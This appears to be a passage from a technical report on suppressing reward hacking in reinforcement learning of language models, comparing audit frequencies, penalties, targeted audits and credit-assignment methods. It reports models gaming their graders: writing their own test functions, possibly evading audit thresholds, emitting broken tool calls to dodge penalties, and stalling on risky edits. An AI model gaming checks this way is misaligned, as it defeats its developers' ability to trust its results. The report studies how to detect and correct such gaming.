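| Audit score only, no fine | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |

(A negative share means that the audit score rose by more than the cheap score.)

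Across the three equal-fine schemes, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand that an interval entirely above zero would favor frequency, and that one entirely within 3 points of zero would fit Becker's model.

Most of the improvement in win rate came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits and added another half a point. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by about 0.10 points at 2%, 0.28 at 5% and 0.08 at 20%, so auditing 5% was the most efficient. Results at 5% also varied the most from run to run, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

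The share of unearned reward was almost the same at 2% and 5%, so it would have misled a developer who watched nothing else. The final audit score also barely differed, at 1.72 and 1.71, compared with 1.67 without audits.

Part of the advantage of frequent audits may come from bringing more of the accurate score into training rather than from deterrence. At a 5% audit rate, audits without fines gained 1.4 points over no audits, while audits with fines gained 4.3, so the fine probably accounts for about two thirds of the effect. Wang and colleagues did not test audits without fines at 20%, where the accurate score replaced a fifth of all rewards.

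The schemes also differ slightly in their average incentive, even though the expected fine is the same. Suppose that the policy adds one unit of unearned reward to an output already above the tolerance. It gains 1 if no audit follows and loses $F$ if one does, for an expected change of

$$(1-p) - pF = -p \qquad \text{when } pF = 1.$$

The expected loss is 0.02 under the rare scheme and 0.2 under the frequent one. Both are small, but some of the measured difference could come from this gap in expected loss and not from the noise. The same formula shows why weaker fines had so little effect in the pilot runs. With an expected fine of 0.1 or 0.3, extra unearned reward still gives a net gain on average, and these fines closed only 17% and 20% of the gap in unearned reward between no audits and full audits. An expected fine of 1 closed 44%.

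### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

When rewards are pass or fail, the developer can choose audits by how strongly each exploit would otherwise be reinforcing itself. In a normalized group of $K$ answers where $k$ pass and the rest fail, every pass has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

In a group of 16 answers, the normalized advantage of each passing answer is 3.75 if only one passes, 1.68 if four do, 0.97 if eight do, and 0.25 if fifteen do. An exploit on a problem the policy rarely passes is therefore reinforced most strongly, and catching it prevents the most harm. Passes on these problems are also more likely to be exploits, since the policy seldom solves them without one.

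Li and colleagues turned this into a simple rule. At each step, the groups are sorted by their number of passing answers, and every pass is audited in the group with the fewest, then in the next group, until the budget runs out. The rule needs only the results of the initial check. They proved that, among rules that select whole groups by pass count and use a fixed penalty, this one leaves exploits with the least total advantage, as long as the value of an audit doesn't rise with the number of passes in a group.

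The main test used the programming environment in which Qwen3-4B learned to define its own test function. Each step had 16 problems with 16 answers each, and the budget covered a third of the passing answers. Training lasted 40 steps, with the reflected penalty for caught exploits. Only the choice of answers to audit differed between the audited runs:

| Last ten steps | Fewest passes first | Random groups | Random single answers | No audits |
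|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful exploits, share of all answers | 0–0.2% | 36–52% | 46–56% | 53% |
| Answers that define their own tests | 0.1–0.4% | 84–95% | 91–93% | 98% |

The ranges cover three runs each, except for the single run without audits. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first removed the exploit within about ten steps. It used about half as many audits as either random method, because the budget was a fraction of the passing answers, which became fewer once the exploits were gone. In the first five steps, while the policies were still similar, 55% to 63% of this method's audits found an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups.

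The difference carried over to problems outside the training set. On those problems, the starting policy exploited the grader in 14.9% of its answers. That rate was between 49% and 62% after training with random group audits, and at most 0.3% after training with the targeted rule. Accuracy on these problems showed no detectable difference. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle, one run with random group audits ended with exploits in 50% of training answers, compared with 0.1% for the targeted rule. Accuracy on new Countdown-Code problems was also 5.3 points lower with random audits.

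The second row of the table matters because an answer can define its own tests and still be correct. Such an answer passes the hidden tests and earns the full reward, so the update reinforces the habit. In the runs with random group audits, how often the policy exploited successfully depended mostly on how hard the problem was. On the easiest third of held-out problems, only 1.9% of its answers were successful exploits, but 98.6% defined their own tests. On the hardest third, the figures were 31.8% and 94.0%. A developer who counted only successful exploits on easy problems would have concluded that the policy had little tendency to exploit.

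Auditing every passing answer doesn't eliminate exploits if the penalty is too mild. In three runs, Li and colleagues did a full audit but gave caught exploits only the same reward as ordinary failures. Between 1.4% and 21.1% of late answers were still successful exploits, and up to 43% defined their own tests. With the reflected penalty and the same full audit, successful exploits disappeared and at most 0.12% of answers defined their own tests.

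The selection rule could be improved. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a developer can get correct labels for only some prompts and must use the policy's own consensus for the others. Li and colleagues adapted its selection criterion, which favors prompts where a true label would change the advantages most, and gave their version the true labels in advance. It matched the fewest-passes rule in Countdown-Code with 648 audits instead of 1,403. Developers couldn't use this version in practice because it needs the audit results before choosing which outputs to audit, but a good predictor of those results might achieve some of this reduction.

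### A budget too small for any penalty to rescue

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that partial audits suffice when their correction outweighs the pressure toward exploits from the unaudited reward. In the programming environment, the threshold was between 10% and 20% of passing answers. With a 20% budget, the fewest-passes rule reduced exploits to 0.12% and 0.27% of late answers in two runs. With a 10% budget, exploits made up 40% and 45% of late answers.

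Li and colleagues then kept the 10% budget and lowered the reward for a caught exploit from −2.5 to −11.5. At first this seemed to solve the problem:

| Stage of training | Exploits, share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Start | About 24% |
| Steps 16–20 | 2.0% |
| Steps 36–40 | 10.2% |
| Within ten further steps, after restarting the optimizer | 44.9% |

A developer who stopped at step 20 would have reported that a heavier penalty could replace more than half of the audits. By step 50, the policy exploited the grader more often than it had at the start. The restart doesn't fully explain this increase, because the exploit rate had already risen fivefold before it. Short evaluations are therefore especially risky for rare, heavy penalties, which can suppress a behavior for a while without providing enough correction to keep it down.

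Strengthening the correction after normalization did work at 10%. Li and colleagues multiplied the change that each audit made to its group's advantages by 3.1, which avoids normalization's limit on the effect of a larger penalty. Late exploits fell to 0.04% with a third as many audits as the original budget. This was a single 40-step run, so it is unknown whether the exploit would have come back here too.

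Whether to audit whole groups or single answers also depends on the size of the penalty. With 40% of passing answers audited at random and a reward of −11.5 for caught exploits, auditing single answers led to a late exploit rate 32 to 39 points lower than auditing whole groups did. Auditing single answers spreads the audits out, so more groups contain a caught exploit. In each of those groups, the extreme penalty also shrinks the positive advantage of any uncaught exploits. Random whole-group audits don't change the advantages in unaudited groups. With a reward of 0 for caught exploits, auditing whole groups did slightly better.

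Li and colleagues tested whether a developer can predict before training if an audit budget is large enough. They sampled the starting policy's answers to about 1,000 prompts, calculated the advantages under the planned audit scheme, and added up the advantages of all exploits. If the sum was negative, they predicted that exploits would fall below 2% of answers by the end of the run. If it was positive, they predicted that exploits would stay at 10% or more. The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs, and in 13 of the 16 runs for which they had recorded it in advance.

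Four of the six misses came from runs with the −11.5 penalty. The forecast also failed for the continued run in the table above, where it predicted an exploit rate below 10%. So the forecast is least reliable for the designs that are the main subject of this report.

A more negative sum also doesn't mean a better scheme. One rule that audited parts of groups had a lower sum than the fewest-passes rule throughout training, yet ended with 48% exploits, compared with 31% for the fewest-passes rule. The forecast also requires many audits. A panel of 1,000 groups in Countdown-Code had 5,250 passing answers to check, more than three times the number checked in an entire audited training run. The forecast makes sense when a failed run would cost much more than the audits.

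### Why an unbiased correction can train worse

Another approach to a small budget is inverse-propensity correction, which weights each audited output by the inverse of its audit probability and which group normalization undoes. It comes from survey sampling, where the Horvitz–Thompson estimator estimates a total by dividing each sampled value by $p$, the probability of sampling it. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) describes this as letting each sampled unit represent $1/p$ units of the population.

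For audits, let $a$ be the reward for passing and $c$ the reward that a caught exploit would get if the developer audited everything. With an audit probability of $p$, a caught exploit receives $a+(c-a)/p$, and its expected reward is

$$(1-p)\,a + p\left(a+\frac{c-a}{p}\right) = c.$$

Without group normalization, the expected gradient is then the same as under a full audit. But this is the same trade of severity for frequency as before, with the same noise. The variance of the reward is $(c-a)^2(1-p)/p$. In Countdown-Code, where $c-a=-2$ and $p=0.28$, the standard deviation is 3.2, although the rewards for passing and failing differ by only 1.

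Datta and Polson retell an example by the statistician Debabrata Basu in which an estimator is unbiased but every estimate it can produce is absurd. A circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh only Sambo, who is representative, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on choosing the elephant at random, with a probability of 99/100 for Sambo and the remaining 1/100 split equally among the other 49. If the draw picks Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's weight is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If it picks Jumbo, the largest, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The average over all possible draws is exactly the herd's true weight.

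Training uses one draw at each step. If a step goes too far in a bad direction, later steps start from the damaged policy, so the errors may not cancel as they would in repeated estimates of a fixed quantity. Clipping and Adam are also nonlinear, so an unbiased gradient estimate doesn't guarantee an unbiased parameter update.

Li and colleagues tested inverse-propensity correction without normalization in Countdown-Code. It brought late exploits below 1% in all three runs, about as well as the fewest-passes rule did with a similar number of audits. But its final accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower. Its answers hit the length limit more often, which explains only part of the gap, since accuracy among complete answers was still 4.5 to 5.9 points lower.

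They also tried a correction from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman that avoids the trouble with normalization. It audits whole groups at random, calculates the normalized advantages with and without the audit results, and divides the difference by the probability of auditing the group. This correction is unbiased too, and it also reduced exploits to about 2% or less, but accuracy on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with the fewest-passes rule.

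Li and colleagues ran full audits to test whether the full audit, which both corrections imitate on average, is a worse target. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the fewest-passes rule. They then kept the group correction but gave groups with fewer passes a higher chance of an audit, and one such run recovered 6.8 points of accuracy. The loss therefore came from the randomness of the correction and from how the audits were distributed, though they could not identify which part of the randomness was responsible. In the programming environment, the group correction did about as well as the fewest-passes rule, so the loss of accuracy varies by task.

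Survey statisticians often accept a little bias to avoid this kind of noise. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* replaces very small sampling probabilities with a minimum value before dividing by them, which adds a small bias but reduces the variance by more. A developer could limit audit corrections in the same way, but this would weaken deterrence for the outputs least likely to be audited.

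Another option is to drop all unaudited groups from the update, so that no uncaught exploit earns reward. In Countdown-Code, this suppressed exploits as effectively as the fewest-passes rule. However, answers late in training averaged 1,148 tokens, compared with 749 under the fewest-passes rule, and 34% of answers to new problems contained no final answer, almost always because they had reached the length limit.

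### Random or targeted audits

Wang and colleagues also tested a targeted audit, which checked an output whenever the cheap reward model scored it above a second reward model, from a different model family, by more than a fixed threshold. With a fine of 20, this gave a win rate of 73.1%, the highest of any partial audit, and reduced the unearned share of the reward gain to 0.05. Wang and colleagues had set the threshold to select 5% of the original policy's outputs, but the share rose to 8.2% as training increased the disagreement between the two reward models. The targeted audit gained 0.26 points per thousand audits and random audits at 5% gained 0.28, so Wang and colleagues conclude that random audits are just as efficient.

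Li and colleagues found random audits nearly useless. This conflicts less than it seems to with Wang and colleagues' result, partly because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured whether answers improved, and with random audits at 5% they did, though a fifth of the reward gain was still unearned. Li and colleagues tested whether one specific exploit disappeared from a policy that already used it in a quarter of its answers.

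The more important difference is whether the penalty was large enough to make up for the exploits that went unaudited. In the programming environment, the reflected penalty cut a caught exploit's reward by 6. With a third of passes audited at random, an exploit still earned 3.5 − 0.33 × 6 ≈ 1.5 on average, well above the 0.5 for an honest failure. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty as audits became rarer, so unearned reward above the tolerance always lost a little on average, and their algorithm did not normalize the penalty away. When Li and colleagues scaled their correction the same way, using inverse-propensity correction without normalization, random audits also suppressed the exploit, but they reduced accuracy more than audits of the groups with the fewest passes.

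The targeting rules also serve different purposes. Disagreement between reward models indicates which outputs are suspicious, whereas pass counts indicate where an exploit would be reinforced most. The fewest-passes rule therefore has an advantage only in groups with pass-or-fail rewards, and it would need some adaptation for continuous scores.

If audits follow a predictable rule, the policy can learn to evade them. Wang and colleagues looked for evasion with a method from tax economics, where an unusual number of incomes just below a tax threshold suggests that people adjust what they report. They fitted a smooth curve to the disagreement scores of all training outputs after step 100, leaving out a narrow window just below the audit threshold. Under targeted audits, the window held 3.7% more outputs than the curve predicted. Under random audits, which have no threshold, the excess was 0.1%.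 The difference of 3.6 points is weak evidence of evasion, because its 95% interval, from −0.2 to 7.6, includes zero. Any evasion was also limited to scores near the threshold, since the overall share of outputs above it rose during training.

Both studies used small models and short tasks. Wang and colleagues ran their audit experiments on one policy with 1.7 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues used models with 3 and 4 billion. Answers were at most about 2,000 tokens long. Li and colleagues trained for only 40 steps after the exploit appeared, so their results don't show whether even the successful schemes suppress it for longer. Long agent trajectories would make the counting problem worse, because each one takes more compute to generate and a training step usually contains fewer of them. With 64 trajectories per step, a 1% exploit rate and 2% of trajectories audited, the developer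 would catch an average of one exploit about every 78 steps.

Targeting can also lose its advantage as the policy changes. In runs where a caught exploit received only the failure reward, exploits spread to easier problems, and the share of exploits in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. The eight groups with the fewest passes then held no more exploits than eight random groups. A developer who targets audits should therefore keep some of them random. The random audits would cover groups that the targeting rule skips and give an estimate of the overall exploit rate that doesn't depend on the rule being right.

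## Assigning blame within a long trajectory

An audit gives one verdict on a whole attempt, and GRPO applies the resulting penalty equally to every token. In the date-parsing attempt, 99.7% of the tokens had no part in the exploit. A small mistake can also go almost unpenalized. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an account of how the company trained its coding model, notes that one failed tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward.

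*Credit assignment* means dividing a reward or penalty among the parts of a trajectory. GRPO assigns credit to the trajectory as a whole, while other methods assign it to individual turns or tokens. Those methods need some evidence about which turn or token was responsible, and rare penalties provide little.

### Why innocent tokens usually recover

Most innocent behavior also occurs in attempts that nobody penalizes, and there it gets positive advantages that cancel the blame. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, work this out for actions that raise the risk of failure, and the same algebra holds for any reward. Suppose an action occurs in a fraction $q$ of attempts and lowers the expected reward from $s$ to $s-d$. The mean reward is then $s-qd$, so attempts with the action have an average advantage of $-(1-q)d$. Multiplying by how often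 the action occurs gives its expected contribution to the update:

$$-q(1-q)\,d.$$

Innocent behavior has $d=0$, so its expected contribution to the update is zero however large the penalty is. An exploit has a positive $d$ if its expected penalty outweighs its gain, and the update then discourages it. This effect is strongest at $q=0.5$ and less than a tenth as strong when the exploit already appears in 98% of attempts.

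This is an average over many attempts, and a single group can be far from it. Suppose long comments appear in a random half of all attempts and have nothing to do with cheating. The net push on them in one group is the sum of the advantages of the attempts that contain them. This sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to half the square root of the sum of all squared advantages in the group. For the date-parsing group without normalization, the standard deviation is 0.71 if no audit takes place, 0.94 if the audit replaces the exploit's reward with the reflected penalty of −1, and 4.92 if the replacement is −10. Group normalization fixes it at 1.32 in all three cases, but at −10 the caught attempt accounts for 86% of the variance with or without normalization.

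The push on the exploit grows in proportion to the number of catches, while the random push on the comments grows only with its square root. After one catch at −10, the push on the exploit is about 1.9 times the typical push on the comments. After 100 catches, the ratio is about 19.

But an attempt has many such habits, and after only a few catches, at least one of them will probably have been penalized every time by chance. With 20 unrelated habits, each present in half of all attempts, there is a 72% chance that at least one was present in all of the first four caught attempts. After ten catches, the chance is about 2%. A run that catches one exploit every 78 steps, like the long-trajectory example in the discussion of audit rates, needs more than 300 steps to reach four catches.

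Longer trajectories make the averaging slower. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured the *noise scale* $\nu$ of GRPO's gradient, defined as the gradient's variance divided by the squared length of its mean. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, $\nu$ rose from 144 to 4,032 as the task grew from 5 to 200 actions. They approximate the cosine similarity between the true gradient and an unbiased estimate from $B$ trajectories as $1/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$. For a batch of 64, this gives 0.55 for the short task and 0.125 for the long one. Their rewards lay between 0 and 1, so a large penalty could make the estimate even noisier.

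Even a correct average doesn't guarantee recovery, because an update on one action also changes the probability of similar ones. Liu and colleagues took one gradient step on a single action in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and found that the probabilities of other actions shifted too, most strongly for the same action in other contexts. They also found that some useless repetitions became more frequent during training even though they were more common in failed attempts. They attribute this to spillover from good actions in similar contexts, and reduced it by also training the policy to classify actions as good or bad. Spillover from penalizing a caught attempt could discourage honest edits to test files, while spillover from rewarding those edits could sustain the exploit.

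### Delay as a guide to blame

One way to divide the penalty is to give more of it to later actions. The standard tool for this is *generalized advantage estimation*, or GAE. It uses a critic, the reward-predicting network from PPO. With $V(s)$ for the reward that the critic predicts from a state $s$ onward, $r_t$ for the reward after action $t$, and $\gamma$ for a discount factor, the surprise at step $t$ is

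$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the advantage adds up this surprise and the later ones, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda=0$, an action gets credit only for the immediate change in the prediction. At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, it gets credit for the whole remaining reward minus the prediction. Smaller values of $\lambda$ reduce noise but make the credit depend more on the critic's accuracy.

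Suppose an uninformed critic predicts the same value $v$ at every turn. If $\gamma=1$, every surprise before the last is zero, and the last is $R-v$, where $R$ is the final reward. The advantage at turn $t$ is therefore $\lambda^{T-t}(R-v)$. With $\lambda=0.95$ and $T=40$, the last turn gets a weight of 1.0, the exploit at turn 31 gets 0.63, and the first turn gets 0.14. Each of the nine harmless turns after the exploit therefore gets more blame than the exploit does.

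The table gives the share of the total blame that falls on each part of the attempt, assuming 40 turns of 500 tokens each:

| Rule | Turns 1–30 | Turn 31 | Turns 32–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, as in GRPO | 75% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Decay of 0.95 per turn | 54% | 3.6% | 42% |
| Decay of 0.80 per turn | 11% | 2.7% | 87% |
| Decay of 0.95 per token | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Blame from the first wrong turn onward | 0% | 10% | 90% |
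| Blame only on the identified turn | 0% | 100% | 0% |

No decay rate assigns turn 31 more than 4% of the blame. How long before the penalty an action occurred helps identify the cause when the decisive action tends to come last, but an agent that replaces the test function may keep working for a long time afterward.

Decay per token is much worse. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) shows that with a $\lambda$ of 0.95, almost none of the final reward reaches distant tokens. In the date-parsing attempt, 4,500 tokens follow turn 31, so the weight on the exploit would be about $10^{-100}$. Only the last 90 tokens would get more than 1% of the penalty. Those probably belong to the agent's closing message, so the policy would learn to report its work differently but nothing about the test function.

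Developers have two common remedies. The first is to give the critic and the policy separate values of $\lambda$. *VAPO* (2025) adopts this from an earlier method, VC-PPO, which used 1 for the critic, so that the critic at least learns from the undiminished final reward, and 0.95 for the policy. The second, which Wei and colleagues take from *VAPO*, makes the policy's decay depend on the trajectory's length $H$ by setting $\lambda = 1-1/(\alpha H)$. For 20,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.5$, the exploit gets a weight of 0.64 and the first token 0.14, almost the same as with 0.95 per turn. With $\alpha=1.5$, the weights are 0.86 and 0.51, which is close to equal blame.

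A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 produces similar weights but also changes the goal of training. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per turn, 20 idle turns at the end of an attempt would reduce a penalty to 36% of its size, so an attempt likely to end in a penalty would score better if it went on longer.

### What a trained critic can add

A critic is useful when its prediction drops at the exploit. Suppose that an audit checks 25% of attempts, a caught exploit scores −10, and an uncaught one scores 1. An exploit is then worth 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75 on average. Suppose also that honest work from the same point is worth 0.5 and that the policy exploits 40% of the time. Before turn 31, an accurate critic predicts 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.75 = −0.4. At turn 31, its prediction changes by −1.35 if the policy exploits and by +0.9 if it continues honestly.

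With $\lambda=0$, the exploit has an advantage of −1.35 whether or not anyone audits the attempt. A critic trained on a few audits can therefore give a negative advantage to exploits that escaped them, which no method based only on each attempt's own reward can do. The audit's outcome is treated as luck. It produces a surprise at the last turn of −8.25 if the exploit is caught and +2.75 if it isn't. These average to zero across attempts. With $\lambda=0.95$, 63% of the surprise reaches turn 31, so an uncaught exploit has an advantage of +0.38 and a caught one has −6.5.

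A critic doesn't make up for a penalty that is too small on average. If the audit checks only 2% of attempts, an exploit is worth 0.78 on average, more than honest work, so training with an accurate critic would reinforce the exploit.

The greater difficulty is training an accurate critic. Wei and colleagues trained theirs on 250 batches of 64 trajectories before they started training the policy. If 1% of those 16,000 trajectories contained an exploit and the audit checked 2%, the critic's training data would include about three penalties. The critic might learn nothing from them, or it might predict a low reward for anything that resembles those three attempts, even in topic or comments. Such a mistake would affect the advantages in every later attempt, audited or not.

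Extra information can help the critic. Wei and colleagues gave theirs the grading tests and the target state, which the policy could not see. This doesn't bias the gradient as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the action being evaluated. The audit's verdict violates this condition. A critic that received it would predict −10 from the first turn of a caught attempt, so its prediction would not drop at turn 31 and no turn would get any blame.

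Critics do help on long tasks with ordinary success rewards. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in a command-line terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. With 128 or 512 trajectories per batch, PPO with a critic scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher than GRPO. With 2,048 trajectories, the difference was at most 0.6 points. PPO with 128 trajectories matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. So a critic can replace some of the averaging over trajectories, but in these tasks it had thousands of informative outcomes to learn from.

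*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a critic's predictions change mostly between turns. In 2,048 trajectories of a search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance within a trajectory. The method therefore applies the decay once per turn, then shifts credit among the tokens of each turn without changing the turn's average. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 48.1% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 40.9% for PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. Without the shift among tokens, it answered 41.8% correctly. The best decay tested was 0.80 per turn, but the trajectories analyzed averaged only eight turns. Over 40 turns, the same decay gives the exploit at turn 31 a weight of 0.13 unless the critic detects it.

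### Blame for the situation before the exploit

A critic can also make the policy avoid situations that lead to a penalty. Suppose the agent reads the test file at turn 30 in half of its attempts, and exploits happen only after it has done so. Reading the tests is legitimate work. With the numbers above, the critic's prediction is −0.4 after the agent reads the file and 0.5 otherwise, so it is 0.05 before the choice. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is −0.45 for reading the file and +0.45 for not reading it.

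More data would not correct this, because the critic's estimate is accurate. Reading the tests does lower the expected reward, given how the policy currently behaves. Equal blame also discourages reading the tests on average, but only through the attempts that are caught. The critic discourages it in every attempt, including those that go on honestly.

The outcome depends on which behavior changes first. If the policy stops exploiting, the value of the state after reading the tests rises to 0.5, and reading them is no longer blamed. If the policy stops reading the tests first, the critic gets few attempts from which to learn that reading them has become safe. The exploit rate falls in both cases. But in the second case, the policy has had little training in working honestly with the tests open, so the exploit could return on a task that requires reading them.

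None of the experiments cited here measured this effect of a critic, but similar behavior has appeared in commercial training. When Cursor trained its Composer model on real use, part of the reward came from the edits the model made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because an edit it had not made could not lower its reward.

### Comparing steps taken from the same state

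GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) extends GRPO's comparison of whole attempts to single steps that start from the same state. Suppose three of the eight date-parsing attempts reach turn 31 with identical files and identical test results. One replaces the test function and scores −10, and the other two edit the parser and score 1 and 0. The mean is −3, so the step advantages are −7, +4 and +3. This compares the exploit directly with what the policy could have done instead, and it needs no critic.

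It does need matching states, which are common in household tasks and online shops, where many attempts pass through the same room or page. In programming, two attempts usually have different files after a few edits, so by turn 31 nearly every state would be unique. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, give no step-level advantage to a step without a match. Matched steps can be uninformative too. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) points out that the step advantages are zero when all continuations from a state have the same return, as they would if every continuation were an exploit that got caught.

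*GAGPO* (2026) replaces a critic's prediction with the average return of matched states and then applies GAE. This avoids training a second network, but a single −10 penalty would dominate the average of a small group.

*RELACE* adds a judgment in hindsight. After an attempt ends, the policy's own network computes the probability of each action twice, once in the original context and once with the final outcome added. Actions that become more probable the second time get more weight. If the outcome were the audit's finding, the action that replaced the test function would probably get more weight. The method also removes every negative step-level correction from successful attempts, to protect good actions from noise. An uncaught exploit is scored as a success, so this rule would protect it too.

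*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) has the policy summarize its work and cite the turns that mattered, then matches similar cited turns across attempts. A turn gets extra blame if at least two failed attempts cite a matching turn and no successful attempt does. A single caught exploit could never meet this condition. Even if two exploits were caught, an attempt with an uncaught exploit would count as a success, and it would cancel the extra blame if it cited a matching turn. The policy also chooses the citations, so training could favor summaries that leave the exploit out.

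Step comparisons are noisier than whole-attempt comparisons because they use fewer samples. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes the two and gives the step comparison more weight when the policy's output was improbable. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the success rate was 85.9% with whole-attempt credit alone, 84.6% with step credit alone, 93.1% with the best fixed mixture, and 96.9% with the adaptive mixture. Randomly shuffling the adaptive weights within each trajectory lowered the success rate to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get the finer credit. A new exploit would usually be improbable, so the step comparison would get more weight at first and less once the policy used the exploit regularly.

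### Experiments with success rewards, not rare penalties

All of these methods improved success rates, but in experiments where the policy mostly had to learn from rare or delayed success:

| Method | Task | Gain in success rate | Penalties during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic, Wei and colleagues | Terminal tasks | Up to 5.9 points over GRPO with small batches, none clearly with large ones | None reported |
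| Turn-level GAE with token corrections, Ren and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B model | 8.7 points over GRPO | None reported |
| Matched citations, Yin and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus, 8B and 32B models | 8.5 and 5.6 points over the strongest baseline | For invalid summaries or citations |
| Matched states and hindsight, Chakrabarti and Indurthi | ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop, 1.5B model | 5.5 and 5.6 points over GiGPO | None reported |
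| Adaptive mixture, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | 3.8 points over the best fixed mixture | 0.1 for an invalid action |

None of them tested a rare, large penalty. The penalties in the last column are for mistakes that a program can detect every time. Many of the gains were also measured in a single training run per setting. Zhang, who surveyed 69 papers up to July 2026, says current methods have mostly been evaluated on trajectories of 5 to 30 turns.

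When a task rewards success, many actions each contribute a little to the outcome, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A penalized exploit, however, is often a single recognizable act, so finding it directly may be easier than estimating the value of every turn.

### Running the task again from the middle

A developer can locate the exploit by restoring the state after a given turn, letting the policy continue several times, and auditing the results. VinePPO uses repeated continuations like these to estimate values in mathematical reasoning. Running eight continuations from each of 40 turns would require 320 audits for one caught exploit, which is more than most developers could do.

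For an exploit that leaves a trace, a binary search needs far fewer audits. The replaced test function stays in place, so every continuation from after turn 31 fails the audit. Continuations from earlier turns fail only if the policy exploits again. The search takes at most six rounds, or 48 audits, to find the first turn after which all eight continuations fail. If the policy exploits 40% of the time, the chance that all eight continuations from a clean state fail is below 0.1%. If it exploits 95% of the time, the chance is 66%, and the search will probably pick too early a turn.

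The environment also has to return to exactly the same state. Feeding the earlier text back to the policy is not enough, because a server, a database or another user may have changed in the meantime. Zhang shows that the text, actions and rewards alone may not determine whether an action helped or hurt. A coding task in a sandbox is one of the easier cases, because the developer can save the files and processes after each turn.

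### Asking a language model where the exploit happened

A language model can read the finished trajectory and identify the responsible turn. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the policy's own network for this, but evaluates actions given a successful outcome. Zhang cautions that knowing the outcome isn't enough to distinguish bad luck from a bad decision. This matters less for exploits, since replacing a test function is recognizable from the act itself.

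Judges of single steps make mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that a model trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions gave low scores to many correct ones, especially on harder problem sets. These errors add up over many turns. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of the turns that don't contain the exploit, it flags about two of the 39 such turns in the date-parsing attempt. Even if it detects the exploit 90% of the time, only about a third of the turns it flags contain the exploit. That is still far better than blaming all 40 turns equally, when only 2.5% of the blamed turns contain it.

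The same imbalance makes it harder to train a better judge. If one of 40 turns is wrong, a judge that labels them all correct is still right 97.5% of the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) avoids this by multiplying two scores, one for leaving correct steps alone and one for catching wrong steps, so a judge that gives every step the same label gets a product of zero. The product also stays at zero until the judge catches its first wrong step, so 30% of the reward depends only on whether the judge's overall verdict is right.

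*Know When to Stop* (2026) describes one way to use the judge's finding in the update. Its method, VPPO, finds the first wrong step, rewards the steps before it, and penalizes that step and all later ones. This suits a mathematical proof, where a mistake invalidates what follows. In the date-parsing attempt, it would clear the first 30 turns but put 90% of the blame on the nine turns after the exploit. A turn that reports success based on the fake test may deserve blame, but an unrelated documentation fix doesn't.

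### Masking some of the tokens

Without any judge, a developer can use the policy's own probabilities to decide which tokens to penalize. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, do this for mathematical answers. Their method applies reinforcement learning only to the answers it considers wrong, so the correct tokens in those answers get blame without the usual compensation from good answers. To limit the damage, it scores each token by

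$$-\log p \cdot (1-h),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability and $h$ is the policy's uncertainty at that position, scaled to between 0 and 1. The half of the tokens with the highest scores get the penalty. These are mostly tokens that were improbable although the policy was fairly certain of something else. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing the mask lowered accuracy on three competition benchmarks by 1.1, 2.1 and 4.7 points.

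The mask works better for occasional mistakes than for learned behavior. Once a policy has learned to replace the test function, each token of the replacement is highly probable and gets a score near zero, so the mask would exempt the exploit from the penalty. Even in the best case, where all 60 tokens of the exploit get the penalty, they are only 0.6% of the 10,000 tokens that get it.

Excluding whole outputs from the penalty can create a loophole. Cursor at first excluded from training any examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for doing so. Cursor fixed this by including the broken calls as negative examples.

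### Penalizing the step that the audit identifies

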